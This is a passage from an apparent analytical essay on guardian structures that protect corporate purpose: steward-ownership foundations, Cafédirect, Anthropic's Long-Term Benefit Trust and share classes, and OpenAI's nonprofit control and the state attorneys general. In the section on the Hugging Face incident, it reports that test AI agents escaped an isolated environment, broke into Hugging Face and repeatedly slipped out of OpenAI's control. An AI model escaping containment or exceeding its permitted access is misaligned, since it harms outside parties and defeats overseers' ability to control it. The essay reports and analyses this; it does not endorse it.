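The foundation has another reason to be strict. *Steward Ownership and Other Hybrid Group Structures* (Cools and Bueken, 2025) describes it as part of a network that promotes steward-ownership and invests in steward-owned companies. If the foundation let one well-known company be sold for a profit, the others would have reason to doubt their own protection. The Reuters trustees, by contrast, had no other companies to consider. But the network may not want to seem difficult to companies it hopes to recruit, and if it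 has invested in a company, it may care about that company's finances as well as its purpose.

It is hard to say how many companies have given a foundation such a veto, because totals for steward-ownership also include groups like Bosch that use a different structure. The Purpose Foundation was still adding companies to its published list in June 2026, so the model is spreading. There is no well-known case of the foundation refusing a sale, or of a court deciding whether a refusal was valid, so its veto at Ecosia appears to be untested after eight years. The veto may discourage attempts to sell, or Kroll may never have wanted to sell.

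### Drift without a vote

These vetoes suit a sale or an amendment because each is a single decision. But a company can move away from its purpose through many ordinary decisions, none of which needs the guardian's consent.

Cafédirect used to sell tea and hot chocolate as well as coffee, and the manager of a Tanzanian tea cooperative once served as the growers' representative among its guardians. Cafédirect bought 40 tonnes of tea in 2021 and under 8 tonnes in 2022. In 2025 it decided to sell only coffee. This was a reasonable decision for a company that had just lost £1.2 million in a year, and it helped return Cafédirect to profit. But the tea growers lost a buyer, and none of the three rights obviously gave the guardians a say in the decision.

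The benefits to coffee growers have also varied without any change to the company's principles. Cafédirect bought 1,775 tonnes of coffee in 2022 and 850 in 2023, and the Fairtrade premiums it paid fell from about £645,000 to £299,000. This was probably due in part to the unusually large stocks it had built up after Brexit. By 2025 its purchases had recovered to 2,114 tonnes. A guardian looking only at the 2023 figures could have mistaken a temporary fall for a change of policy.

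A company can depart from even a precise rule in its articles. From 2010 Cafédirect modified its formula for giving away one third of its profits, because in a year of losses the formula would have left its growers' charity with nothing. In 2022, for example, it gave the charity £100,000 when its profit was only £44,000. Cafédirect reported that in 2025 it met the commitment in the articles for the first time in 15 years. The change was generous to the charity, but directors with different motives could have given less than the formula required. The guardians could not have used their veto to prevent this, because there would have been no resolution to refuse and a veto cannot order a company to pay.

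Ecosia's managers could also drift from its purpose without breaching either restriction. They cannot take out profits, but they could raise salaries or spend more on advertising, which would leave less profit for trees. They could also choose cheaper planting projects where fewer trees survive. Someone would have to examine the spending to notice, and the foundation's right to refuse a sale gives it no reason to do that every month.

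Cafédirect's guardians are better placed to notice drift from the company's purpose because they appoint a director. The board meets at least four times a year to approve budgets and large spending, and its members receive financial and operational reports a week beforehand. The guardians' nominee has only one vote in seven, but can object before a decision is made and warn the guardians. Having a director can also help extend the purpose to more of the business. After the Bewley's purchase, Cafédirect moved the Grumpy Mule brand entirely to Fairtrade coffee, which no veto could have required.

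## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its Class T share

Anthropic's guardian, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a single "Class T" share. The share pays no dividend and has no vote on most matters that go to shareholders, but its holder can elect and remove a majority of the board, four of seven directors. Cafédirect's guardians choose one of that company's seven directors.

Anthropic's ordinary shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, cites a press estimate that the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion. No other guardian share described so far has been used to protect the purpose of a company that investors valued so highly.

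### A trust without beneficiaries

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and its directors must balance that purpose against profit and the interests of people the company affects. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it explained that a public benefit corporation's directors may consider the public, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. The founders wanted most of the directors to also answer to someone other than shareholders.

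Their argument was about externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal for people who have no part in it. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can negotiate or go elsewhere, but someone harmed by another person's misuse of a model cannot. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large externalities. It meant the trust to intervene in rare, high-stakes decisions, such as whether managers test new models carefully for catastrophic risks or rush to be first to market, and not in ordinary commercial ones.

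Most trusts hold property for beneficiaries, who can sue the trustees. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, which exist to pursue an aim and need no human beneficiary. Anthropic's trust is one of these, and its purpose is the same as the company's.

The trust has no beneficiary to hold the trustees to their duties, so someone else must be able to do it. The trust agreement gives this role to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. Members of the public, whose interests the trustees are supposed to protect, apparently cannot enforce the trust's rules.

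The trust has places for five trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic. Its board chose the first five after a year-long search:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation
- Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US.

Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), a majority of the trustees now appoints new ones after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

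### Late appointments and empty seats

The trust received its power in stages. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a right to elect one director at first and eventually three. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, or sooner if the company reached certain funding milestones. Anthropic chose this gradual transfer because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untried design and thought a young company worked better with fewer people to consult.

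The trust had planned to elect a director in September 2023, according to a reposted copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about an earlier version of the company's charter by AI Lab Watch, a blog that monitors AI companies. The trust's first appointee, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, did not join the board until May 2024. By then Matheny and Christiano had both left the trust, and more than a year passed before Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, filled one of the vacancies.

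The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April, but Kreps resigned in May. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October. Going by these dates, the trust's appointees held a board majority for only a few weeks that spring.

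The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, and under the charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally had the deciding vote in a tie. Nothing suggests that the board ever split this way, and directors chosen by the trust may often agree with Amodei. But for at least four months, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, the trust could not have relied on its own appointees to outvote management.

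The trustees have also changed often. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined them. In July Anthropic (2026) added Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the physicist joined in October, days before the company published its plans for the listing.

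Later that month, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees: Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs. Cuéllar was no longer among them, and the fifth seat was empty. Shah was the only trustee left from 2023, while all seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still at the company. A new trustee has to rely heavily on the company to explain what it is doing.

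Christiano, one of the original trustees, had founded an AI safety research organisation. None of the four on Lichtenberg's list has a similar background. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with experience of running large institutions may be better at choosing directors, which is the trust's main job, but worse at noticing when a technical decision breaks a promise.

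### What changed at the stock-market listing

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of share that would give the seven co-founders voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company priced its shares, describes the resulting five classes:

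| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, now four of seven | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
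| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The number of votes on the founders' Class F share adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the total, so issuing new shares cannot dilute it as the cinema company diluted Greenhalgh. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg, so their combined vote is higher than 50.1%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would not affect the Class F share.

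If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders in effect decide. For example, if Class A holders voted 60 to 40 for a candidate, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, which Vonk points out could take five years or thirty.

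Outside investors lost some power at the listing. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it created a board seat for its newer investors to fill. According to loops, shortly before the listing the preferred shareholders still elected one director, the common shareholders elected two, and the trust elected four. Now shareholders fill all three seats outside the trust's control by a general vote, and the founders have a majority of that vote.

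The trust kept its four seats, but Zinner reports that filling one of them requires additional approval. If someone other than the trustees gives that approval, the trust can fill only three of seven seats on its own, which is not a majority. The Reuters trustees' step-in votes had a similar weakness after the merger with Thomson, because the trustees needed the Thomson family's cooperation to use them successfully against an outsider.

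The trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee. The trustees must notify the same committee before they appoint a new trustee. This gives management a chance to object to a candidate before the trustees vote, but no right to refuse one.

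Class T has no expiry date. Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so a new majority of ordinary shareholders would need more than a year to replace all the directors it elects. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave. "Run" seems too strong, since the trustees will still choose directors rather than make the company's decisions, but the trust's position should become stronger when no one else holds a permanent majority of the general vote.

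### Why choosing directors differs from a veto

According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Anthropic's prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They advise the company and choose most of the directors, who supervise its managers. These directors are not the trustees' agents. They owe duties to the company and its shareholders and must use independent judgment, so following the trust's instructions would not be a defence for a bad decision.

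Suppose Anthropic's managers decided to save money by deleting the stored weights of a retired model, despite the company's promise to keep them. If the trust had a veto over deletion, the managers would need its written consent, and the trust could protect the weights by refusing. With only a right to choose directors, the trust would have to take several steps:

1. The trustees would have to find out about the plan, which managers might consider too minor to bring to the board.
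2. They would have to persuade the directors to stop it, though the directors could reasonably decide that the money was better spent elsewhere.
3. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove the ones they had elected and appoint others.
4. The new directors would have to win a vote of the whole board and give the managers new instructions.

The managers could finish deleting the files long before the fourth step. The trustees would also hesitate to take the third step, because removing four directors of a listed company over one old model would alarm investors and staff. Replacing Britoil's whole board over a missed research grant would have been similarly drastic. The trustees would probably save that power for a much more serious matter.

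The Class T share gives the trust some rights to advance notice. According to loops' description of the pre-listing charter, the trust must be told before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares changes hands. These notices could help when a new owner is about to acquire the company and its stored models. The examples loops gives do not include deleting a model.

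The trust would also find it difficult to go to court. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit with its purpose, but only if those suing own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. The trust owns one share with no claim on profits, so it would probably need to join with larger shareholders to sue. It could, however, dismiss its directors without giving a court any reason.

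The right to appoint directors is much more effective than a veto at making a company act. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, set a budget for safety research or order managers to carry out the retirement interviews that Anthropic has promised its models. The national directors of The Times could stop Murdoch from dismissing Evans but could not give Evans a budget, as four sympathetic directors on a board of seven could have done.

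Some accounts, such as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also describe the trust as able to block important decisions. A majority of the board can block decisions, but that power belongs to the directors. In 2023, Anthropic described the trust itself as having only the right to be notified.

The trust's influence is difficult for outsiders to judge. For example, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing and releasing potentially dangerous models, required the board to approve any changes in consultation with the trust. The trustees could object, but the directors made the decision. Anthropic revised the policy in 2026, and there is little public evidence of what the trust advised or whether its advice changed anything.

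The trust's purpose would also limit what it could do for AI systems. The trustees must use their powers to help Anthropic balance its shareholders' interests, the interests of those it affects, and its public purpose, which refers to the benefit of humanity. They could argue that keeping promises to models makes those models more trustworthy and so benefits people. But if keeping a promise harmed people, or merely cost money that Anthropic could spend on safety, the trustees would have good reason to let the company break it.

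### Who can overrule the trust

Under the 2023 design, the trustees would normally agree on any changes to the trust with the board or the other shareholders. But under what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, because the company would have more experience with the arrangement and more would be at stake. Anthropic's announcement did not give the percentages.

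AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* points out that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing its undisclosed percentage thresholds and who held the voting shares. If the threshold were 75%, for example, three allied investors with 80% of the votes could easily abolish the trust, but it would be fairly safe if those votes were spread among hundreds of people who disagreed with one another.

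The charter protected the Class T share well. According to AI Lab Watch, the version it examined allowed changes to the trust's provisions only with the support of at least 75% of the board and enough shareholders to meet a separate "Transfer Approval Threshold". On a board of seven, 75% means six directors, so if the trust had elected four of the seven, at least three of its appointees would have had to agree.

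The charter in force shortly before the listing was also strict. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes, according to loops. No clause let other shareholders override the trust. Delaware law also normally gives a class of shares its own vote on charter amendments that would harm its special rights, much as section 630 does in Britain. If the charter doesn't cover mergers, a merger can sometimes get around that protection, but it generally needs the board's approval.

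These rules protect the trust's share but not necessarily the trust itself, which is governed by a separate trust agreement. Loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust must be in that agreement, which was not public at the time. If enough shareholders could rewrite the agreement, they could replace the trustees, and the new trustees could then consent to giving up the share without violating the charter.

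Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October, sets out the company's plans for the listing. Mowshowitz concluded from it that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. Loops's reading seems to conflict with his because it describes the charter from before the listing, when neither Class F nor Class E existed. Loops expected Anthropic to amend that charter again when it gave the founders special votes.

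If Mowshowitz is right, at least one way of overruling the trust no longer depends on ordinary shareholders. The Class E share gives employees a vote on what Popular AI calls "specified protections", which would plausibly include changes to the trust. The trust's security would then depend on how large a majority of employees must agree, which Mowshowitz's summary does not mention. A simple majority of staff who have just heard a popular chief executive argue persuasively for a change would be much easier to get than 85% of all employees.

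Class F also affects who can meet any threshold that counts general votes. Suppose shareholders could overrule the trust with 75% of those votes. The founders' company would hold 50.1%, so it would need another 24.9%, or about half of Class A's votes. If the threshold were 85%, it would need about 70% of Class A's votes. Outside investors could not meet either threshold without the founders, because Class A has only 49.9% of the votes in total.

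### Whether a guardian should be removable

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call the shareholders' power to end the trust a "kill switch" and see it as the trust's best feature. They worry that guardians whom nobody can remove may harm investors and damage the mission they are supposed to protect. According to their summary of the same title on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026), a supermajority of shareholders can both terminate the trust and remove the directors it appointed.

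Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the trustees "don't want to be thrown out". He thought they could push the company in a certain direction but would back off if investors strongly objected. He also noted that the trust chooses most but not all of the board, and that some board decisions need a supermajority. He acknowledged that nobody had tested the arrangement and that it could slow a fast-moving business.

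This is a good argument for investors, and a reasonable one for a guardian with a purpose as broad as Anthropic's, since five trustees could misunderstand what benefits humanity and do great damage with four board seats. It is much weaker for a guardian that protects one specific promise. People want to break a promise when it becomes hard to keep, which is also when investors would be most likely to threaten the trustees. A guardian that backed off then would protect only promises that are easy to keep. There would also be less need for a kill switch, because a guardian whose only power was to stop the company from deleting some files could hardly ruin it.

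Fried and Reiter were also writing in May 2026, before shareholders were asked to approve the founders' special votes, and described a check that investors had on the trustees. If the founders and employees can now overrule the trust, the people it supervises have a similar check, and trustees who want to keep their positions would have reason to avoid a serious quarrel with Dario Amodei and his co-founders. Amodei is both the chief executive whom the board oversees and a member of the company that holds Class F.

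According to KSL, Anthropic's case for the founders is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This has some merit, because they designed the trust and gave it power over their own company when nobody forced them to, and public shareholders would probably care less about its purpose. Requiring the employees' agreement would also stop the founders from acting alone. In 1989 the MP Dave Nellist suggested giving Jaguar's golden share to the company's workers, and Class E gives Anthropic's employees a small part of that role. But employees depend on management for their jobs, and many own ordinary shares whose price might rise if a strict guardian disappeared.

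Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and said it was not ready to recommend it to others. Law professors from Yale and Harvard and outside lawyers had helped look for weaknesses. Anthropic had to make the trust hard to evade when the stakes were high, while leaving room to fix a design that was unlikely to be right the first time. That is a fair reason to have some way to amend the trust, but it does not explain why the public had to wait years to learn who could amend it, since publishing the threshold would not have made the trust any less flexible.

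Loops noticed that the pre-listing charter implied the trust had signed a "Voting Agreement" with other parties, and thought this agreement might restrict which directors the trust could appoint. The secrecy also kept outsiders from checking this. Days before the October filing, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. By contrast, Cafédirect, a far smaller company, prints its guardians' rights in its annual accounts.

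The trustees have at least begun to address the public directly. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust. If Anthropic breaks a promise that the trustees wanted it to keep, they could use the commentary to tell the public, provided the company agrees to print it.

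## OpenAI's nonprofit control and the attorneys general

OpenAI's guardian, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation, has a very large financial interest in the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the common equity, then worth about $130 billion. Its control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions meant to keep that control in place.

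### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI launched a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary's management.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last.

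In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give up nonprofit control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would make grants for health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed for changes. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October.

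### What Class N stock can do

The company's charter lets the Foundation's board appoint and remove directors, but only the right to appoint is exclusive. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of OpenAI's critics, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Suppose the company has 100 shares with one vote each, and the Foundation holds 26. If everyone votes, removing a director takes 67 votes, so the other shareholders would need 67 of their own 74 to remove someone the Foundation supported. If new share issues cut the Foundation's holding to 15%, they would need 67 of 85, which is easier. In either case the Foundation would choose the replacement, so investors could remove a director they thought too cautious but could not appoint one of their own.

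Class N also carries a veto. California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement between Bonta and the nonprofit, lists the decisions for which the company needs the Foundation's written approval:

- amending its corporate governance guidelines
- changing the part of its charter that states its mission
- selling or liquidating the company, or selling material assets
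- issuing more Class N stock
- creating other shares that can vote for directors, with some exceptions
- changing its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder, "including by way of merger".

The wording about mergers is valuable because it blocks a possible way around class rights. But none of these reserved matters would stop the company from deleting a retired model, since deletion is not a sale.

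All these rights last only as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock, and the attorneys general did not reserve a veto over that decision.

The Foundation's ordinary stake gives it money that most guardians lack, but also a reason to avoid disrupting the business. At the 2025 valuation, a delayed release that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation $1.3 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when caution might serve the public better. Because the Foundation would spend its gains on charity, its directors could sincerely believe that a faster release serves the mission.

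### What the two states required

California and Delaware obtained nearly the same commitments. The most important one requires OpenAI's directors to decide safety and security issues by the mission alone, setting aside shareholders' financial interests and every other interest. On other matters, they can balance the mission against profit. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security issue, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rule covers. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission might also conflict.

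The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce risks, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the memorandum, the committee is also to have an "effective approval right" over safety and security, through a contract between the Foundation and the company. Neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public.

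The committee's chair, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company. He can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. This access helps only if managers tell the directors about a problem. The memorandum does not bar the committee's other members from serving on both boards.

The company must also provide the Foundation with the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, this addresses the common worry that a guardian will lack the resources to do its job.

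The memorandum requires the Foundation to give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in Class N's rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The period starts only once Bonta's office has all the material facts, and the office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The office cannot block any of these actions itself, so if it objected, it would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. The list does not expressly include surrendering the Class N stock, though a surrender would probably count as a change of control. Delaware also requires advance notice of significant changes in governance.

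Some of the conditions are weaker than they appear. The company must publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain counts this as a real concession but points out that the promise would have to be in the legal charter to bind the company. Anthropic's public promise to preserve model weights is similarly easy to withdraw.

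### Attorneys general as guardians

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, whose duties include supervising charities, because a charity has no owners, and often no identifiable beneficiary, who could sue directors for misusing its assets. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). No comparable public official acts for the people Anthropic's trust is meant to benefit, as far as the trust's published terms show.

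OpenAI has two layers of guardians, with the Foundation overseeing the company and the attorneys general overseeing the Foundation. If the Foundation's directors kept a reckless board in office, or the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, an attorney general could sue them for breaching their duties to the mission. Attorneys general can also issue subpoenas and bring cases under laws unrelated to a company's constitution.

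Of the two agreements, the memorandum has the clearer enforcement terms. It sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. A future attorney general and the Foundation could therefore end it without anyone else's consent, much as ministers redeemed Britoil's golden share once they were satisfied with BP. The Foundation is California's only counterparty, so the state would probably have to enforce many of the company's duties through it. In Delaware, Jennings formally stated that she did not object to the restructuring, on condition that OpenAI kept its commitments. Her published summary gives no expiry date, and she can also rely on her general authority over Delaware nonprofits.

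An elected guardian has to consider voters as well as beneficiaries. The first clause of the memorandum is about keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California, which Bonta listed alongside safety and charitable assets in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Lawson had likewise used the Britoil share to get jobs for Scotland. This is not improper, but most of humanity cannot vote in California, and a guardian who wants several things from a company may trade one for another. The next attorney general may also care less about AI.

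An attorney general might be able to help AI systems because no model can sue. If a charity's stated purposes included preserving a developer's retired models, an attorney general might be able to sue its directors for neglecting that purpose. A judge would first have to accept the purpose as charitable, perhaps because old models are useful for research. OpenAI's mission mentions only humanity, so Bonta and Jennings have no duty to protect its models.

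### Requests for delay and the Hugging Face break-in

The best evidence that the safety committee has used its authority comes from a private lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and Kolter testified at the trial in May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no resistance from the company.

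By September, Musk's suit had not undone the restructuring, and the Foundation still held its Class N stock. The suit revealed more about the committee's work than OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, but Kolter's testimony does not establish which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether it did so before or after the restructuring. Getting managers to accept a request is also an easier test of the committee's power than enforcing an order they oppose. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or someone he designates decides by default whether a model is safe to release, so the committee has to step in to stop a release.

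Two months after Kolter testified, experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. About 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI staff had seen agents exchanging messages as early as May but had not understood why this mattered. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and testing resumed three days later.

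The power to halt a release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee might have prevented it through its wider authority over model development, for example by requiring better isolation or monitoring, if it had known about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told the committee about them before the attack. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

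Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The safety committee consists of part-time directors, while the company has thousands of employees. The Foundation has the right to demand staff, but its directors must choose to use it. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

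### Nine directors on both boards

The two states required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter who did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement. After the appointment, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sat on both boards. If all eleven voted on whether to dismiss the company's directors, a majority would be six. Kolter and Christiano would therefore need the support of four people who also sit on the company's board and who, in an extreme case, would be voting to remove themselves.

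The memorandum's remedy is annual training to remind directors who serve on both boards that their duty is to the mission. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer provide it. Training may help a director who is confused about which role applies in a meeting, but it is less likely to help one who understands the conflict and favors the company.

Some directors also have business interests connected to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also reports that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own stakes in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

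Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement gives stronger protection than earlier plans, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She warned that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed, because it has to publish so little.

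Aprill is right that the current structure improves on the December 2024 plan, which gave the nonprofit no right to appoint directors and no power to halt a release. But the nonprofit has much less control than it did under the structure OpenAI had until 2025. It used to control the management of the whole business, and OpenAI had promised to reserve AGI for it to govern. Now its direct authority is mostly over safety, and on everything else it has to work through the directors it appoints.

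The evidence on divided loyalties is less conclusive. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against that, but he is one of the two directors without a seat on the company's board, so his example is weak evidence of what the other nine would do if stopping a release would cost the company billions. The Foundation's board could reduce Aprill's concern at any time, without changing the charter, by appointing more directors like Kolter and Christiano.

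OpenAI reportedly plans to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that Class N's powers and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after the listing. If the listing reduced Class N's rights, the Foundation would have to approve the change and notify both states first.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. Delaware has also served an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

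On 16 November California sued the company and the Foundation. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) replied that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

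The suit's two legal grounds are California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares. Neither depends on the memorandum, so Bonta could have brought the same claims against an AI developer with no nonprofit and no agreement with the state.

Bonta had good reasons to choose these grounds. To show that directors had broken the mission-only rule, the state would have to prove what they considered when they made a decision, or that they never considered the matter. The memorandum requires only that the company's charter contain the rule, and the charter does. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can instead compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. The memorandum remains in force, and Bonta reserved his other rights when he signed it, so he could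 still bring a claim based on it later.

California wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter far more than the penalties.

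California also sued the Foundation, treating the guardian as partly responsible for the company it controls. This could make the Foundation's directors more willing to use their powers. It could also make people reluctant to serve as guardians, especially if they have broad authority but no staff to keep them informed.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The memorandum already entitled his office to meet the company's senior managers every quarter and to receive timely information about its operations. If the allegation is true, neither those rights nor his subpoenas were enough to get a full account of the incidents. A private guardian without the power to issue subpoenas would have found it even harder to get one.

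## Why a blocking share cannot compel performance: U.S. Steel and Ben & Jerry's

California has asked a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. A veto holder cannot order such changes. A veto keeps things as they are, so it works against actions such as selling a business, amending the company's constitution or deleting a file, but it is much weaker when a company breaks a promise by doing nothing.

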